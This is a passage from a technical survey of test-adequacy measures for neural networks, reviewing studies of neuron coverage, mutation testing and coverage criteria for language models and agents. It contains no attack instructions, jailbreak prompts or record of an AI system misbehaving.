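Tools that search for higher coverage depend on the last claim, but a tester who only wants to grade a finished suite does not need it. Since 2019, several research groups have tested these claims, mostly on image classifiers.

### Whether an active neuron means new logic

Activations do reflect something about the input. Pei and colleagues found that two images of the same digit activate more of the same neurons than two images of different digits do. Xie and colleagues changed all of one network's predictions by switching off about an eighth of its neurons.

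In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) doubt that a neuron is comparable to a line of code. A line either runs or doesn't, and running a new line usually uses a new function of the program. A network's behaviour, however, changes continuously, and what it has learned may lie in the combined pattern of all its activations.

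How much "logic" a suite seems to exercise also depends heavily on the threshold. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, measured neuron coverage at several thresholds, using the same unaltered test images in the same eight networks. Average coverage fell from 85.6% at a threshold of 0 to 22.8% at 0.2, 4.8% at 0.5 and 1.2% at 0.75.

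Finer criteria don't settle the question, because their scores conflict. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, computed eight criteria for 100 networks. Neuron, k-multisection, top-k and both versions of surprise coverage tended to rise and fall together. Boundary and strong-activation coverage also rose and fell together, but their correlation with the others was absent or weakly negative. Some conflict is expected, since the boundary criteria are designed to measure activity outside the training range. Still, these scores can't all be measuring the share of the learned logic that has run.

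A defender of coverage can reply that nobody needs to know what a neuron represents as long as the coverage score predicts failures. Experiments can test whether it does.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

The early evidence came from adding adversarial examples to a test set and observing that coverage rose. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, point out that the enlarged set also had twice as many inputs. In one network, 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 gave a k-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 ordinary photographs instead raised it slightly more, to 64.5%.

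They therefore compared test sets of equal size. They used nine networks, for tasks from reading digits to recognising spoken commands, and seven ways of making adversarial inputs. For steering networks, these were as simple as covering part of the image or changing the light. For each of 29 combinations of network and method, Chen and colleagues built 500 sets of 1,000 inputs, each with a random share of adversarial inputs. They then calculated the rank correlation between that share and the coverage score, and called anything from 0.4 upward at least moderate:

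| Criterion | Correlations of at least 0.4 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 0 of 29 | −0.86 | 0.34 |
| K-multisection | 1 of 29 | −0.99 | 0.58 |
| Top-k | 2 of 29 | −0.98 | 0.53 |
| Boundary | 3 of 29 | −0.67 | 0.79 |
| Strong activation | 5 of 29 | −0.65 | 0.81 |
| Surprise, distance version | 5 of 25 | −0.74 | 0.78 |
| Surprise, likelihood version | 13 of 29 | −0.25 | 0.99 |

For the steering network Chauffeur, k-multisection coverage ranked the test sets almost exactly backwards. Chen and colleagues attribute the generally poor results to adversarial inputs being spread over the same regions of activation as natural ones, so covering more regions does not mean finding more adversarial inputs. The results were nearly the same when they judged the test sets by the share of inputs the network got wrong.

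The likelihood version of surprise coverage did much better, with at least moderate correlations on five of the nine networks. However, this result depends on the upper limit U, which the tester chooses. Chen and colleagues first set U to the highest surprise value of any test input, then lowered it to exclude the most surprising tenth of the inputs. On the digit network, the correlations dropped from at least 0.91 to between −0.23 and 0.08. On one CIFAR-10 network, they dropped from between 0.54 and 0.71 to about −0.85. A likely reason is that many adversarial inputs are among the most surprising ones, and inputs above U don't cover any bucket. U is meant to exclude irrelevant inputs, so a tester who uses it as intended could reverse the ranking of the test sets.

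Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025) found some support for neuron-based criteria in *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics*. They noted that earlier studies assumed a test oracle, and used metamorphic relations to study what happens without one. In their correlation analysis, some of the criteria were useful measures of how comprehensive a test set is. The same criteria were not robust enough in a second analysis, of what the researchers call invariability. Those criteria are therefore worth studying further, but these results give little reason to trust a score on a new network.

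### Whether the faults occur on inputs that matter

The correlations in the table come from sets that contain adversarial inputs. According to Yan and colleagues, a 2019 paper by Li and others had already argued that when high-coverage testing seemed to find faults, the more likely reason was the search for adversarial examples rather than the coverage itself. Aghababaeyan and colleagues also cite studies in which coverage correlated with the number of mistakes when a test set included adversarial inputs, but not significantly when all the inputs were natural.

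Chen and colleagues also found little correlation between coverage and errors. On sets of 1,000 natural inputs, they calculated 61 correlations between a coverage score and the share of inputs the network got wrong. The correlations ranged from −0.21 to 0.20, and about three quarters were not statistically significant.

These low figures don't prove that coverage is useless on natural inputs. Random sets of the same size contain similar numbers of mistakes, and a correlation is much harder to find when the number being predicted barely varies. One of the ImageNet networks was 64.7% accurate, so about 95% of random sets of 1,000 photographs would contain between 323 and 382 mistakes. In the mixed sets, the number of adversarial inputs could be anything from 0 to 1,000.

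But this cannot be the whole explanation. Aghababaeyan and colleagues' measure of variety was correlated with the number of kinds of mistake in random sets of natural images, so such sets do differ in ways that a good measure can detect.

How much the focus on adversarial examples matters depends on the system. The developer of a filter for malicious files has to expect deliberate tampering, so adversarial examples are the right test. A pedestrian detector is more likely to fail because of fog or an unusual coat. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues observe that research on coverage has hardly evaluated the criteria on faults other than adversarial examples, although developers also count mistakes in the model's code and badly chosen training settings as faults.

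### Generating tests for coverage

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether aiming for coverage produces better tests. They used two standard attacks, which search for small changes to an image that make a network give a wrong answer. They added to the attacks' objective a term that rewards spreading activation more evenly over the neurons of a layer, which usually raises neuron coverage. By varying the weight of this term and other settings, they generated 2,095 suites of 100 images each, for four networks that classify digits, two that classify photographs and two that steer.

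They then calculated how neuron coverage was correlated with three properties of a suite. The first was the share of images that the network got wrong. The others were how realistic the images were, according to two automatic measures, and how evenly the network's answers were distributed over the possible classes. For each property there were 64 results:

| Property | Strong positive correlation (0.7 or more) | Negative correlation |
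|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Realism | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Balance between classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Class balance suffers because some classes activate more neurons than others. If images that the network classifies as an 8 activate the most neurons, a search for higher coverage will tend to change images of other digits so that the network classifies them as 8s.

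A correlation of 0.7 is a strict standard, and 23 of the 64 results for wrong answers were positive. But both of the strong correlations came from the same attack on the same digit network, which had ten hidden layers. For a similar network with five hidden layers, the same attack and thresholds gave −0.23 and −0.18. A tester could not know in advance whether their own network would show a strong correlation.

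A more serious objection is that the added term competes with the attack. The attacks succeeded on an average of 65% of images without the term, 53% at its lowest weight and 35% at its highest. Some loss is inevitable when a search optimizes for two goals at once. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using neuron coverage as a goal in this kind of search, but weaker evidence against checking the coverage of ordinary photographs that a tester has already collected. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn only against making neuron coverage the objective, and do not call it useless.

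Yan and colleagues compared DeepHunter, the coverage-guided fuzzer, with a gradient-based attack that ignores coverage. Each generated 1,000 images for each of eight networks. The networks misclassified 62% to 94% of DeepHunter's images and 89% to 100% of the attack's. DeepHunter's images had the higher error rate on only one network, and its largest change to any pixel was at least three times as big as the attack's. Yan and colleagues accept that the pixel comparison is not quite fair to DeepHunter, because rotating a photograph changes many pixels a lot without changing what it shows.

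They also modified the attack to limit any change in coverage, and it still succeeded on almost every image. A suite can thus find many failures without reaching any new neurons, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that undiscovered failures lie in the uncovered part of the network.

### Retraining on the tests

When a test reveals a bug in conventional software, developers fix it. The usual equivalent for a network is to retrain it on the inputs it got wrong. Yan and colleagues generated a large collection of adversarial examples and, in each of ten rounds, added the 250 that raised coverage the most to the training data. They then retrained a network on each of the ten enlarged training sets. Coverage grew, but none of the eleven robustness measures they plotted improved steadily, and the correlations between coverage and robustness were mostly weak.

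In a separate experiment, they compared retraining on examples from coverage-based tools with *adversarial training*, in which the training program keeps generating new attacks on the current version of the network. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, for three networks that read house numbers:

| Retrained on | Ordinary images | DeepHunter's images | Gradient-based attack |
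|---|---|---|---|
| Examples from coverage-based tools | +1.7 to +4.3 | +5.1 to +6.9 | 0 to +1.1 |
| Gradient-based attacks | −3.9 to −6.1 | −4.8 to −5.2 | +44.6 to +50.6 |

Each kind of retraining helped against the kind of change the network had trained on, but did little or nothing against the other. The coverage-based tools mostly gave better results on ordinary images, but one CIFAR-10 network failed to train properly on their examples, and its accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing.

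The gains on house numbers don't show that choosing images by coverage helps, because additional images with different blur or brightness might help however they are chosen. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication of this work, found that examples that raise coverage were no better for retraining than other examples. It also confirmed that gradient-based methods find more failures than coverage-driven methods, and that retraining on those failures does not repair the ones that coverage-driven methods find. A developer who cares about both tampering and bad weather therefore needs tests and training data for each.

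Dong and colleagues studied retraining on a larger scale. They attacked 25 networks with three methods and retrained each network separately on the results of each attack, producing 42 retrained digit networks and 33 retrained photograph classifiers. Their main measure of robustness, the CLEVER score, estimates the smallest change to an image that could alter the network's answer. They found no significant positive correlation between the gain in coverage from the new test inputs and the gain in robustness from retraining. The only significant correlation was negative, between top-k coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10. With such small samples, the study could easily have missed a correlation below about 0.2, but it would probably have detected a strong one.

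In the same study, Dong and colleagues found that networks with higher neuron coverage were slightly less robust, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.29. They ran the same test images through different networks, so this comparison between networks does not show whether a suite with higher coverage is a better test of any one network.

They attribute the failure of retraining to how much it differs from fixing a bug. A programmer can correct one line and leave the rest of the program unchanged, but retraining can change every weight and in effect produces a new model, which may have lost some of the old model's strengths.

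### Comparing coverage with the right thing

Most of these studies assume that a good criterion should give a higher score to a suite that finds more failures, but Kim, Humbatova and colleagues reject this assumption. In conventional software, a single test may crash the program after running very little code, while a large suite may run nearly all the code without finding a fault. Similarly, a suite of only adversarial examples may trigger many wrong answers but leave most ordinary inputs untested, so its coverage need not be higher than that of the original test set.

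This is partly a criticism of how Yuan and colleagues evaluated Neural Coverage. They decided in advance which test sets were better, then checked whether each criterion ranked them in that order. One of the supposedly worse sets consisted of 1,000 test images with adversarial changes that did not alter the network's predictions. They assumed that this set should score below the 10,000 original test images because it was smaller and caused no wrong predictions. Neural Coverage was the only criterion that ranked the two sets this way.

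Kim, Humbatova and colleagues checked the assumption that images with adversarial changes that preserve the predictions must be worse tests than the original images. They used 101 mutants, which are copies of a network with deliberate faults. The original test set exposed 44 of them, and the changed images exposed 46. This result undermines the assumption, although a difference of two mutants in one preliminary experiment does not show that the changed images are better tests. They probably did well because the changes push images closer to the boundary between two classes, where a small fault in the network is more likely to change the prediction.

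The argument also affects how to read the study by Chen and colleagues. A thousand darkened road images may vary less in how they activate the network than a thousand ordinary ones. If so, their low k-multisection coverage score was correct, even though the network steered wrongly on many of them. The criterion would then describe the suite accurately, but the correlation of −0.99 would still contradict the claim that higher scores mean more faults found.

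Kim, Humbatova and colleagues suggest a better method, which uses a series of test sets, each containing the one before it, so that there is no dispute about which is stronger. They would then measure how sharply a criterion responds as the sets improve, ideally using real faults that developers have encountered. No comprehensive collection of such faults exists yet, so they accept mutants as a substitute. One difficulty is that each set is also larger than the last, so a criterion that did little more than count inputs would do well. Chen and colleagues found the same problem in the early evidence. Comparing sets of equal size by the number of mutants they expose would avoid this problem.

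### What low coverage shows

Even if high coverage is poor evidence that a suite finds faults, coverage could still reveal what the suite has missed. This use of code coverage is also less disputed.

Researchers disagree on how well code coverage predicts test quality. Yan and colleagues consider the link well established by many studies, while Harel-Canada and colleagues cite work by Inozemtseva that found no such correlation. *Metamorphic Coverage* (2025) adds some evidence for the sceptics. It proposes a measure for metamorphic tests of conventional software. The measure was four times as sensitive as line coverage to differences in the effectiveness of testing methods, and tests of a database system found 41% more bugs when guided by it than when guided by code coverage.

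Code that never runs is untested, but running it is not enough. Tests could reach 100% line coverage of a sorting function while checking only that the output has as many numbers as the input. A function that returned the list unsorted would pass those tests.

For neural networks, even the argument about low coverage holds only in a narrow case. If a neuron outputs exactly zero for every test input, the weights that carry its output to the next layer are always multiplied by zero, so they could have any value without changing the network's answers on the suite. Those weights are as untested as a line of code that never ran. But there may not be many such neurons. In the two photograph classifiers that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested, ordinary test images covered 95% and 96% of the neurons at a threshold of zero. The tester usually cannot tell which photograph, if any, would activate the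 remaining neurons.

The argument doesn't hold at higher thresholds, because an uncovered neuron may still have contributed to the network's answers, and a bad weight on its output could have made some of them wrong. An empty section in k-multisection coverage isn't a clear warning either, because the same weights process the activations on either side of it. Low boundary coverage may even be desirable, since raising it can require inputs that don't belong to the task.

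## Mutation testing: seeding faults to grade a test suite

*Mutation testing* grades a test suite by putting faults into the system on purpose and counting how many the suite catches. Each faulty copy of the system is a *mutant*, and a rule for making one, such as "replace < with >", is a *mutation operator*. The test inputs stay the same for every mutant.

SMIRK's radar code, which decides when to consult the camera, could make that decision in one line:

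consult the camera if time < 4

Suppose the suite has two test cases. At 2 seconds the answer should be yes, and at 10 seconds it should be no. A tester makes five mutants by replacing the "<":

| Mutant | Answer at 2 s | Answer at 10 s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| time > 4 | no | yes | killed |
| time ≥ 4 | no | yes | killed |
| time = 4 | no | no | killed |
| time ≠ 4 | yes | yes | killed |
| time ≤ 4 | yes | no | survives |

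A suite *kills* a mutant if at least one test fails on it. The surviving mutant shows that the suite lacks a test at exactly 4 seconds. Line coverage could not have revealed this gap, because the first test alone brings it to 100%.

The *mutation score* is

killed mutants / mutants that could be killed.

The score here is 4/5, or 80%, and adding the test case at 4 seconds raises it to 100%. The denominator excludes *equivalent mutants*, which behave exactly like the original. If the radar reported only whole seconds, "time ≤ 3" would always give the same answer as "time < 4", and no test could kill the mutant. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) also excludes duplicate mutants.

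Mutation testing rests on two hypotheses from 1978. One is that programmers usually write nearly correct code, so small changes resemble their mistakes. The other is that tests sensitive enough to catch simple errors also catch complex ones. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites several studies of conventional software, including one at Google, that support the link between mutants and real faults. But programmers don't write a network's weights by hand, and Panichella and Liem warn that the hypotheses do not simply carry over to machine learning.

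### Before and after training

Two 2018 papers applied mutation testing to neural networks. One proposed MuNN, which changes trained networks. The other, *DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues), defined eight operators that act before training and eight that act on the trained model.

A tester can make a mutant before training by giving some of the training images wrong labels or deleting a layer from the code that defines the network, and then training a new model. The tester can also mutate a trained model by adding random noise to some of its weights, or by cutting off a neuron by setting its outgoing weights to zero. Mutating a trained model takes much less computation because it needs no further training. Mutating the data or code is closer to the mistakes developers make, since they mislabel data and mistype code but rarely edit weights.

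In DeepMutation, a test image kills a mutant if the original model classifies the image correctly and the mutant does not. Nearly any suite with thousands of images kills nearly every mutant, so Ma and colleagues count the classes in which a suite kills the mutant. For a digit classifier, a suite that exposes a mutant's mistakes on seven of the ten digits scores 7/10 for that mutant. The final score is the average over all mutants.

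Image sets spread evenly over the classes always scored higher than sets of the same size with about 80% of their images from one class. The mutants also made more mistakes on the even sets, which is better evidence than the scores, because a score that counts classes should favor even sets anyway. Ma and colleagues say they did not design their operators to imitate human faults.

### When a mutant counts as killed

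Training normally starts from random weights, so running the same training program twice gives two different models. Both may classify 95% of photographs correctly but misclassify different ones. If a tester retrained an unchanged program and treated the result as a mutant, some photographs would "kill" it, although it contains no fault.

Jahangirova and Tonella therefore proposed a statistical definition in 2020. Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, apply it as follows:

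1. Train the original program 20 times and the mutated program 20 times.
2. Measure the accuracy of all 40 models on the test suite.
3. Count the mutant as killed if the difference in accuracy is statistically significant (p < 0.05) and the effect size is at least 0.5.

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the change had no effect. The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between the two average accuracies divided by the typical spread between trainings:

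d = |mean of original − mean of mutant| / s,

where s is the pooled standard deviation. The following accuracies are invented. There are only five trainings per program, and the spread is the same in every row to keep the arithmetic simple. The p-values come from an ordinary t-test.

| Program | Accuracy in five trainings (%) | Mean | d | p | Killed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.0, 95.4, 94.8, 95.2, 94.6 | 95.0 | | | |
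| Mutant A | 94.1, 94.5, 93.9, 94.3, 93.7 | 94.1 | 2.85 | 0.002 | yes |
| Mutant B | 94.7, 95.1, 94.5, 94.9, 94.3 | 94.7 | 0.95 | 0.17 | no |
| Mutant C | 94.9, 95.3, 94.7, 95.1, 94.5 | 94.9 | 0.32 | 0.63 | no |

Mutant B survives only because there are too few trainings. With 20 trainings of each program and the same means and spread, p would fall to 0.005 and the suite would kill it. The rule also needs an effect size so that a trivial difference does not count as a kill. With 200 trainings of each program, mutant C's difference of 0.1 percentage points would be significant too, but d would still be 0.32, so mutant C would survive.

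One drawback is that the rule uses only average accuracy. A mutant that is better than the original at recognising cats but worse at recognising dogs by the same amount would survive, even if the suite contained plenty of both.

### DeepCrime's operators and results

Humbatova and colleagues took their 35 operators from three studies of real faults, with 27 coming from their earlier taxonomy. They left out faults that crash the program, because any test would catch those. DeepCrime implements 24 of the operators, including wrong labels, missing training data, a learning rate that is too low and an unsuitable activation function.

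Many mutation operators have a setting, such as the percentage of training data to delete. DeepCrime counts a setting as killable if the training data can kill the resulting mutant, because a model is most sensitive to the examples it learned from. An operator's score is the share of killable settings at which the test suite also kills the mutant. For example, DeepCrime deletes at most 99% of the training data. If the training data kill every mutant that lacks at least 5%, and the test suite kills only those that lack at least 25%, the score is (99 − 25)/(99 − 5), or 0.79. The overall score is the average over the operators.

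Discarding mutants that the training data cannot kill is a practical way to deal with equivalent mutants, but it can exclude real faults. For example, if the training data contain no fog, they cannot kill a mutant that behaves differently from the original only in fog, so that mutant is discarded.

The researchers trained mutants 13,400 times across five systems, which read digits, recognise speakers, recommend films, steer a car and estimate where an eye is looking. Most operators produced mutants that the training data could kill, but that were not trivial to kill. Two operators never produced such mutants on any system they applied to. One stops training from using validation data, and the other changes the *dropout rate*, the share of neurons that training randomly switches off. Of the digit reader's 75 killable mutants, 38 were redundant, because the inputs that killed some harder mutant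 would also kill them.

A useful score should fall when a suite gets worse. Humbatova and colleagues therefore made a weak version of each test set, for example by keeping only the 4,813 digits that the model classified with full confidence. They compared DeepCrime with DeepMutation++, a successor to DeepMutation that changes only finished models:

| System | DeepMutation++: weak set | DeepMutation++: full set | DeepCrime: weak set | DeepCrime: full set |
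|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Speakers | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Steering | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Eye direction | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.93 |

DeepCrime separates the weak sets from the full ones far more clearly than DeepMutation++ does, but part of the difference may come from how the tools score a test set. DeepMutation++ reports the share of mutants that an average input kills, which changes only gradually as inputs are removed. In DeepCrime, a small change in accuracy can move a mutant across the threshold for being killed. *MuFF* (2025) uses DeepCrime's killing rule and score with new operators for already trained models. Ahmed and colleagues report that its mutants are only slightly less sensitive to test set quality than DeepCrime's, so realistic faults are probably not the only reason for DeepCrime's advantage.

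### Reducing the cost

*TensorMutation* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2026) cites a comparison on one small digit-recognition network, where the analysis took less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++ and more than 123 hours with DeepCrime. Few developers would wait that long for a network this small, and larger models take far longer to train.

One way to save time is to make fewer mutants. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues, 2026) rates each mutant on how hard it is to kill and how closely it resembles a real fault, two qualities that were largely separate. The researchers used three collections of real faults to find the operator settings that most often produced mutants above the median on both. Applying this selection to a fourth collection cut the number of mutants from 4,939 to 2,194, but raised the share above the median on both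 qualities only from 22% to 27%.

TensorMutation avoids retraining by using a second network to predict how a fault in the data or code would have changed a trained model's weights. Its dataset contains 25,252 pairs of original models and mutants from 71 training programs, with the pairs from nine programs held out for testing. So far the method works only on simple networks.

### Whether mutants behave like real faults

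A high mutation score is reassuring only if tests that catch mutants also catch real faults. Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested this on 86 real faults with both faulty and corrected versions available. They trained each version five times, made mutants of the corrected one, and recorded which test inputs exposed the mutants and which exposed the real fault.

Let m be the share of trainings in which a given input is right for the original model and wrong for the mutant, and let f be the same share for the real fault. Summing over all test inputs,

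coupling = Σ min(m, f) / Σ m and overlap = Σ min(m, f) / Σ max(m, f).

Suppose that for three images m is 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and f is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. The smaller value for each image adds up to 0.6. Coupling divides this by the sum of the m values, which gives 0.6/1.0 = 0.6. Overlap divides it by the sum of the larger values, which gives 0.6/2.0 = 0.3. The images that expose this mutant often expose the real fault too, but the fault also causes mistakes that the mutant does not.

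The real results were similar to this example. For most operators that act before training, median coupling was above 0.5, with a maximum of about 0.6, while median overlap was only 0.15 to 0.25. Mutants made from finished models scored lower on both measures. Compared with them, mutants made before training had equal or higher median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and equal or higher median overlap for 64.

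Almost any disturbance to a network will flip its answers on borderline images, so a coupling of 0.5 may be weaker support for mutation testing than it sounds. In the TensorMutation experiments, Ahmed and colleagues controlled for this on 12 real faults by changing the weights by the same amount as their tool did, but in random directions. The median overlap with the real faults was 0.117 for these random changes, 0.130 for DeepCrime, 0.181 for TensorMutation and 0.058 for DeepMutation++. TensorMutation's lead was statistically significant only over DeepMutation++. Twelve faults are too few to conclude that DeepCrime's mutants are no more realistic than random damage, but much of the overlap may have little to do with the type of fault.

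Real faults can also be more complicated and more severe than mutants. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) points out that DeepCrime makes one change at a time, whereas a benchmark fault can combine several. On the ten faults with enough data, DeepCrime's mutants typically caused about a quarter as many new mistakes as the real fault. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that developers mostly report faults with obvious effects. If so, we can learn little from these comparisons about the subtle faults that a good test suite is most needed to catch.

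Writing tests to kill some mutants also helps detect others. *DeepMetis* (2021) extended test sets in this way and increased the number of mutants they detected by 63% on average. The extended sets also caught mutants that were not used to generate the new tests. These results don't show whether the extended sets would catch more real faults.

Even with perfectly realistic mutants, a high mutation score would not show that the current model is good, because the score measures only whether the suite detects changes to that model. Suppose a pedestrian detector and its test suite were both built from daylight images. Mutants trained with wrong labels would perform worse in daylight, so the suite could kill every mutant and score 100% despite containing no images taken at night.

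### Mutants of language models and agents

Most testers cannot train a large language model 20 times for each mutant, so they need something else to mutate. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) defines 29 mutation operators for *attention*, the part of a language model that determines how much each word in a text affects the processing of the others. One operator blanks out the mask that controls which words the model may use. These mutants are meant for testing fault-diagnosis tools, not for grading test suites.

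An *agent* is a language model that can act through tools, such as a booking system. *AgentAssay* (2026) makes mutants by changing an agent's prompt, tools, underlying model or context. One operator replaces a word with a synonym, such as changing "Summarize the document" to "Condense the document". The agent should behave nearly the same way after this change, so a surviving mutant of this kind is no reason to add a test.

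In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) studied ten multi-agent systems. In an airline's customer service system, for example, one agent receives every request and passes it to a second that answers common questions or a third that changes seats. One mutant removes the link to the agent that answers questions, and another lets that agent change seats, which the original system forbids. They ran 1,084 mutants with GPT-4.1 mini, now an old model. They ran each test three times and counted a mutant as killed if at least two runs differed from the original system's usual behaviour.

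The best of three ordinary suites killed 72% of the killable mutants when the researchers compared which tools the agents used and how they passed on requests. It caught only 56% of the mutants that could make a forbidden tool call. A larger suite, which also tried every forbidden combination of agent and tool, killed all of them, but only because its own tests determined which mutants counted as killable. Test suites therefore need requests designed to provoke forbidden behavior, since ordinary tasks rarely do.

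These scores may be higher than a working test suite would achieve. A mutant counts as killed here if its behaviour differed from the original's, but a test that checks only the final answer could still pass.

Random variation can also produce false kills. If an unchanged system departed from its usual behaviour in 20% of runs (an invented figure), the chance that at least two of three runs differ would be about 10%. With five such tests, the chance of at least one false kill would be 42%. Kahani and Bagherzadeh accept that some kills may be due to chance. Running the same tests on unchanged copies of each system would show how many kills occur by chance.

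## Coverage for language models and agents

Before measuring coverage for a chatbot or an agent, a tester has to decide what to count. Researchers have proposed four main kinds of item, which require different access to the system:

| What coverage counts | Example of an item | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | One neuron exceeding a threshold | The model's activations for every test |
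| Concepts | A direction in the activations that goes with violence | Activations, and example texts for finding the directions |
| Kinds of request | A policy rule that a test tries to make the model break | The written policy |
| Actions | A call to one tool, or one call followed by another | A log of the agent's actions |

Testers usually can't measure the first two when a supplier runs the model.

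### Neurons in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer divides text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of *blocks*. In each block, attention combines information from different tokens, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

A block computes many numbers, and it is not obvious which ones to count as neurons. Ren and colleagues count the outputs of attention, before and after a final mixing step, and the outputs of the middle and final layers of the feed-forward network. They leave out the numbers that attention uses to compare tokens. By this definition, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has 4,096 + 4,096 + 11,008 + 4,096 = 23,296 neurons in each of its 32 blocks, or about 745,000 in total.

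Each neuron also has a separate activation for every token. Ren and colleagues average these over the text, which keeps the calculation manageable but can hide activity on just a few tokens. If a neuron outputs 0.9 for one token of a 30-token review and zero for the others, its average is 0.03, far below 0.25, the lowest threshold they used.

Some criteria are still practical at this size. For example, k-multisection coverage with 100 sections needs about 75 million records. But path coverage is impractical, since three layers of 4,096 neurons already contain 69 billion paths. Criteria that use each neuron's range on the training data are also hard to apply, because a large language model's training data can run to trillions of words and are rarely public.

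### What neuron coverage responds to

Ren and colleagues selected six models, ranging from 12 million to 7 billion parameters: BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, Llama and T5. The newest dates from 2023, and all are small by current standards. The tasks were classifying news, judging sentiment, spotting duplicate questions, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, translating and summarising. The seven criteria were neuron, k-multisection, boundary and strong-activation coverage, two versions of Neural Coverage, and a newer criterion that counts connections through which one neuron measurably affects another.

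Ren and colleagues first tested whether coverage responds to errors or only to new text. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 slightly altered copies that it still classified correctly or 5,000 that it misclassified. Most coverage scores rose by nearly the same amount in both cases. In models of Llama's type, for example, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with the correctly classified copies and 22.1 with the misclassified ones.

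On average, the erroneous copies added only 0.32% more coverage than the harmless ones, according to the study's summary. Averaging its published table gives about 0.23 percentage points, also negligible. The one larger gap was in models of Llama's type, where neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose by 4.1 points with erroneous copies and 1.9 with harmless ones.

Coverage was much better at measuring variety. The researchers compared the original texts with two suites, one larger than the other, made of altered copies of a small sample. The original texts should score highest and the smaller set of copies lowest. This held in 26 of 33 settings, where a setting is one criterion with one threshold on one model. A random order would be right about one time in six. Three of the seven exceptions came from Neural Coverage and three from neuron coverage at low thresholds, where many scores were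 already close to 100%. With translation and summarisation included, the order was right in 44 of the 55 settings in the paper's tables (its text says 56).

The class-balance experiment compared coverage for three sets of texts: 2,500 from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 2,500 from each of two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 settings. Using coverage to check class balance is mainly useful for texts without labels.

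The last experiment used coverage to guide the generation of new texts. Random changes, such as replacing words with synonyms, produced 1,589 adversarial examples in 10,000 attempts. Keeping texts that raised neuron coverage produced 1,604, and using neuron, boundary and strong-activation coverage together produced 2,045. The success rate rose from 15.89% with random changes to 20.45% with the combined criteria, an increase of 4.56 percentage points, which matches the figure in the abstract. The introduction gives 3.35%, which doesn't match any of the results.

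In relative terms, the combination found 29% more adversarial examples, a larger improvement than readers might infer from "4.56%". But about 2,900 more random attempts would have found as many. Measuring coverage took about 265 seconds for the classification tasks and more than two hours for the generation tasks. The study doesn't report how long random changes alone took, so it is unclear whether guidance saves any time.

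### Counting concepts

A tester who wants to know whether a model refuses harmful requests has little use for a score that rises with any new text. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, propose counting safety concepts instead of neurons. Their criteria should meet three principles:

- Rewording a harmful request should not raise coverage.
- Adding harmless requests should not raise it either.
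- Adding successful *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that make a model produce harmful output despite its safety training, should raise it most.

The method starts with a *calibration set* of 100 harmful requests, drawn evenly from the categories in a benchmark. It runs them through the model and records the *hidden state* for each, which is the list of numbers that one block passes to the next. A standard technique called principal component analysis then finds the 64 directions in which these hidden states vary most. If h(x) is the hidden state for prompt x, μ is the average over the calibration set and vⱼ is direction j, the score of the prompt in that direction is

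fⱼ(x) = vⱼᵀ(h(x) − μ).

In two dimensions, suppose μ is (1, 1), the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and a prompt's hidden state is (6, 6). Subtracting μ from the hidden state gives (5, 5), so the score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. RACC's simplest criterion counts a direction as covered if at least one prompt scores above 5, so this prompt covers it. Two other RACC criteria adapt top-k and k-multisection coverage, using directions in place of neurons.

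Three further criteria measure combinations. The first counts the pairs of directions that the same prompt activates, out of 2,016 possible pairs. The other two divide the calibration requests into 32 clusters. The second counts the clusters that contain a test prompt, and the third counts those with a test prompt far from the centre.

Wei and colleagues compared RACC with five neuron-based criteria on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 7 billion parameters. They used two benchmarks of harmful requests, SorryBench and ORBench. The table shows the average change in coverage, in percent, after they added different prompts to a suite:

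| Added prompts | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New harmful requests | +5.8 | +8.8 | +11.0 | +7.9 |
| Rewordings | +1.7 | +7.8 | +6.7 | +21.7 |
| Harmless requests | +0.8 | +21.6 | +2.7 | +43.3 |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7 | +9.6 | +17.9 | +12.9 |

RACC mostly satisfies the three principles, although rewordings on ORBench still raised its score by more than half as much as new requests did. Harmless requests raised the scores of the neuron-based criteria the most, which is reasonable for measuring general variety but makes these criteria unsuitable for this purpose.

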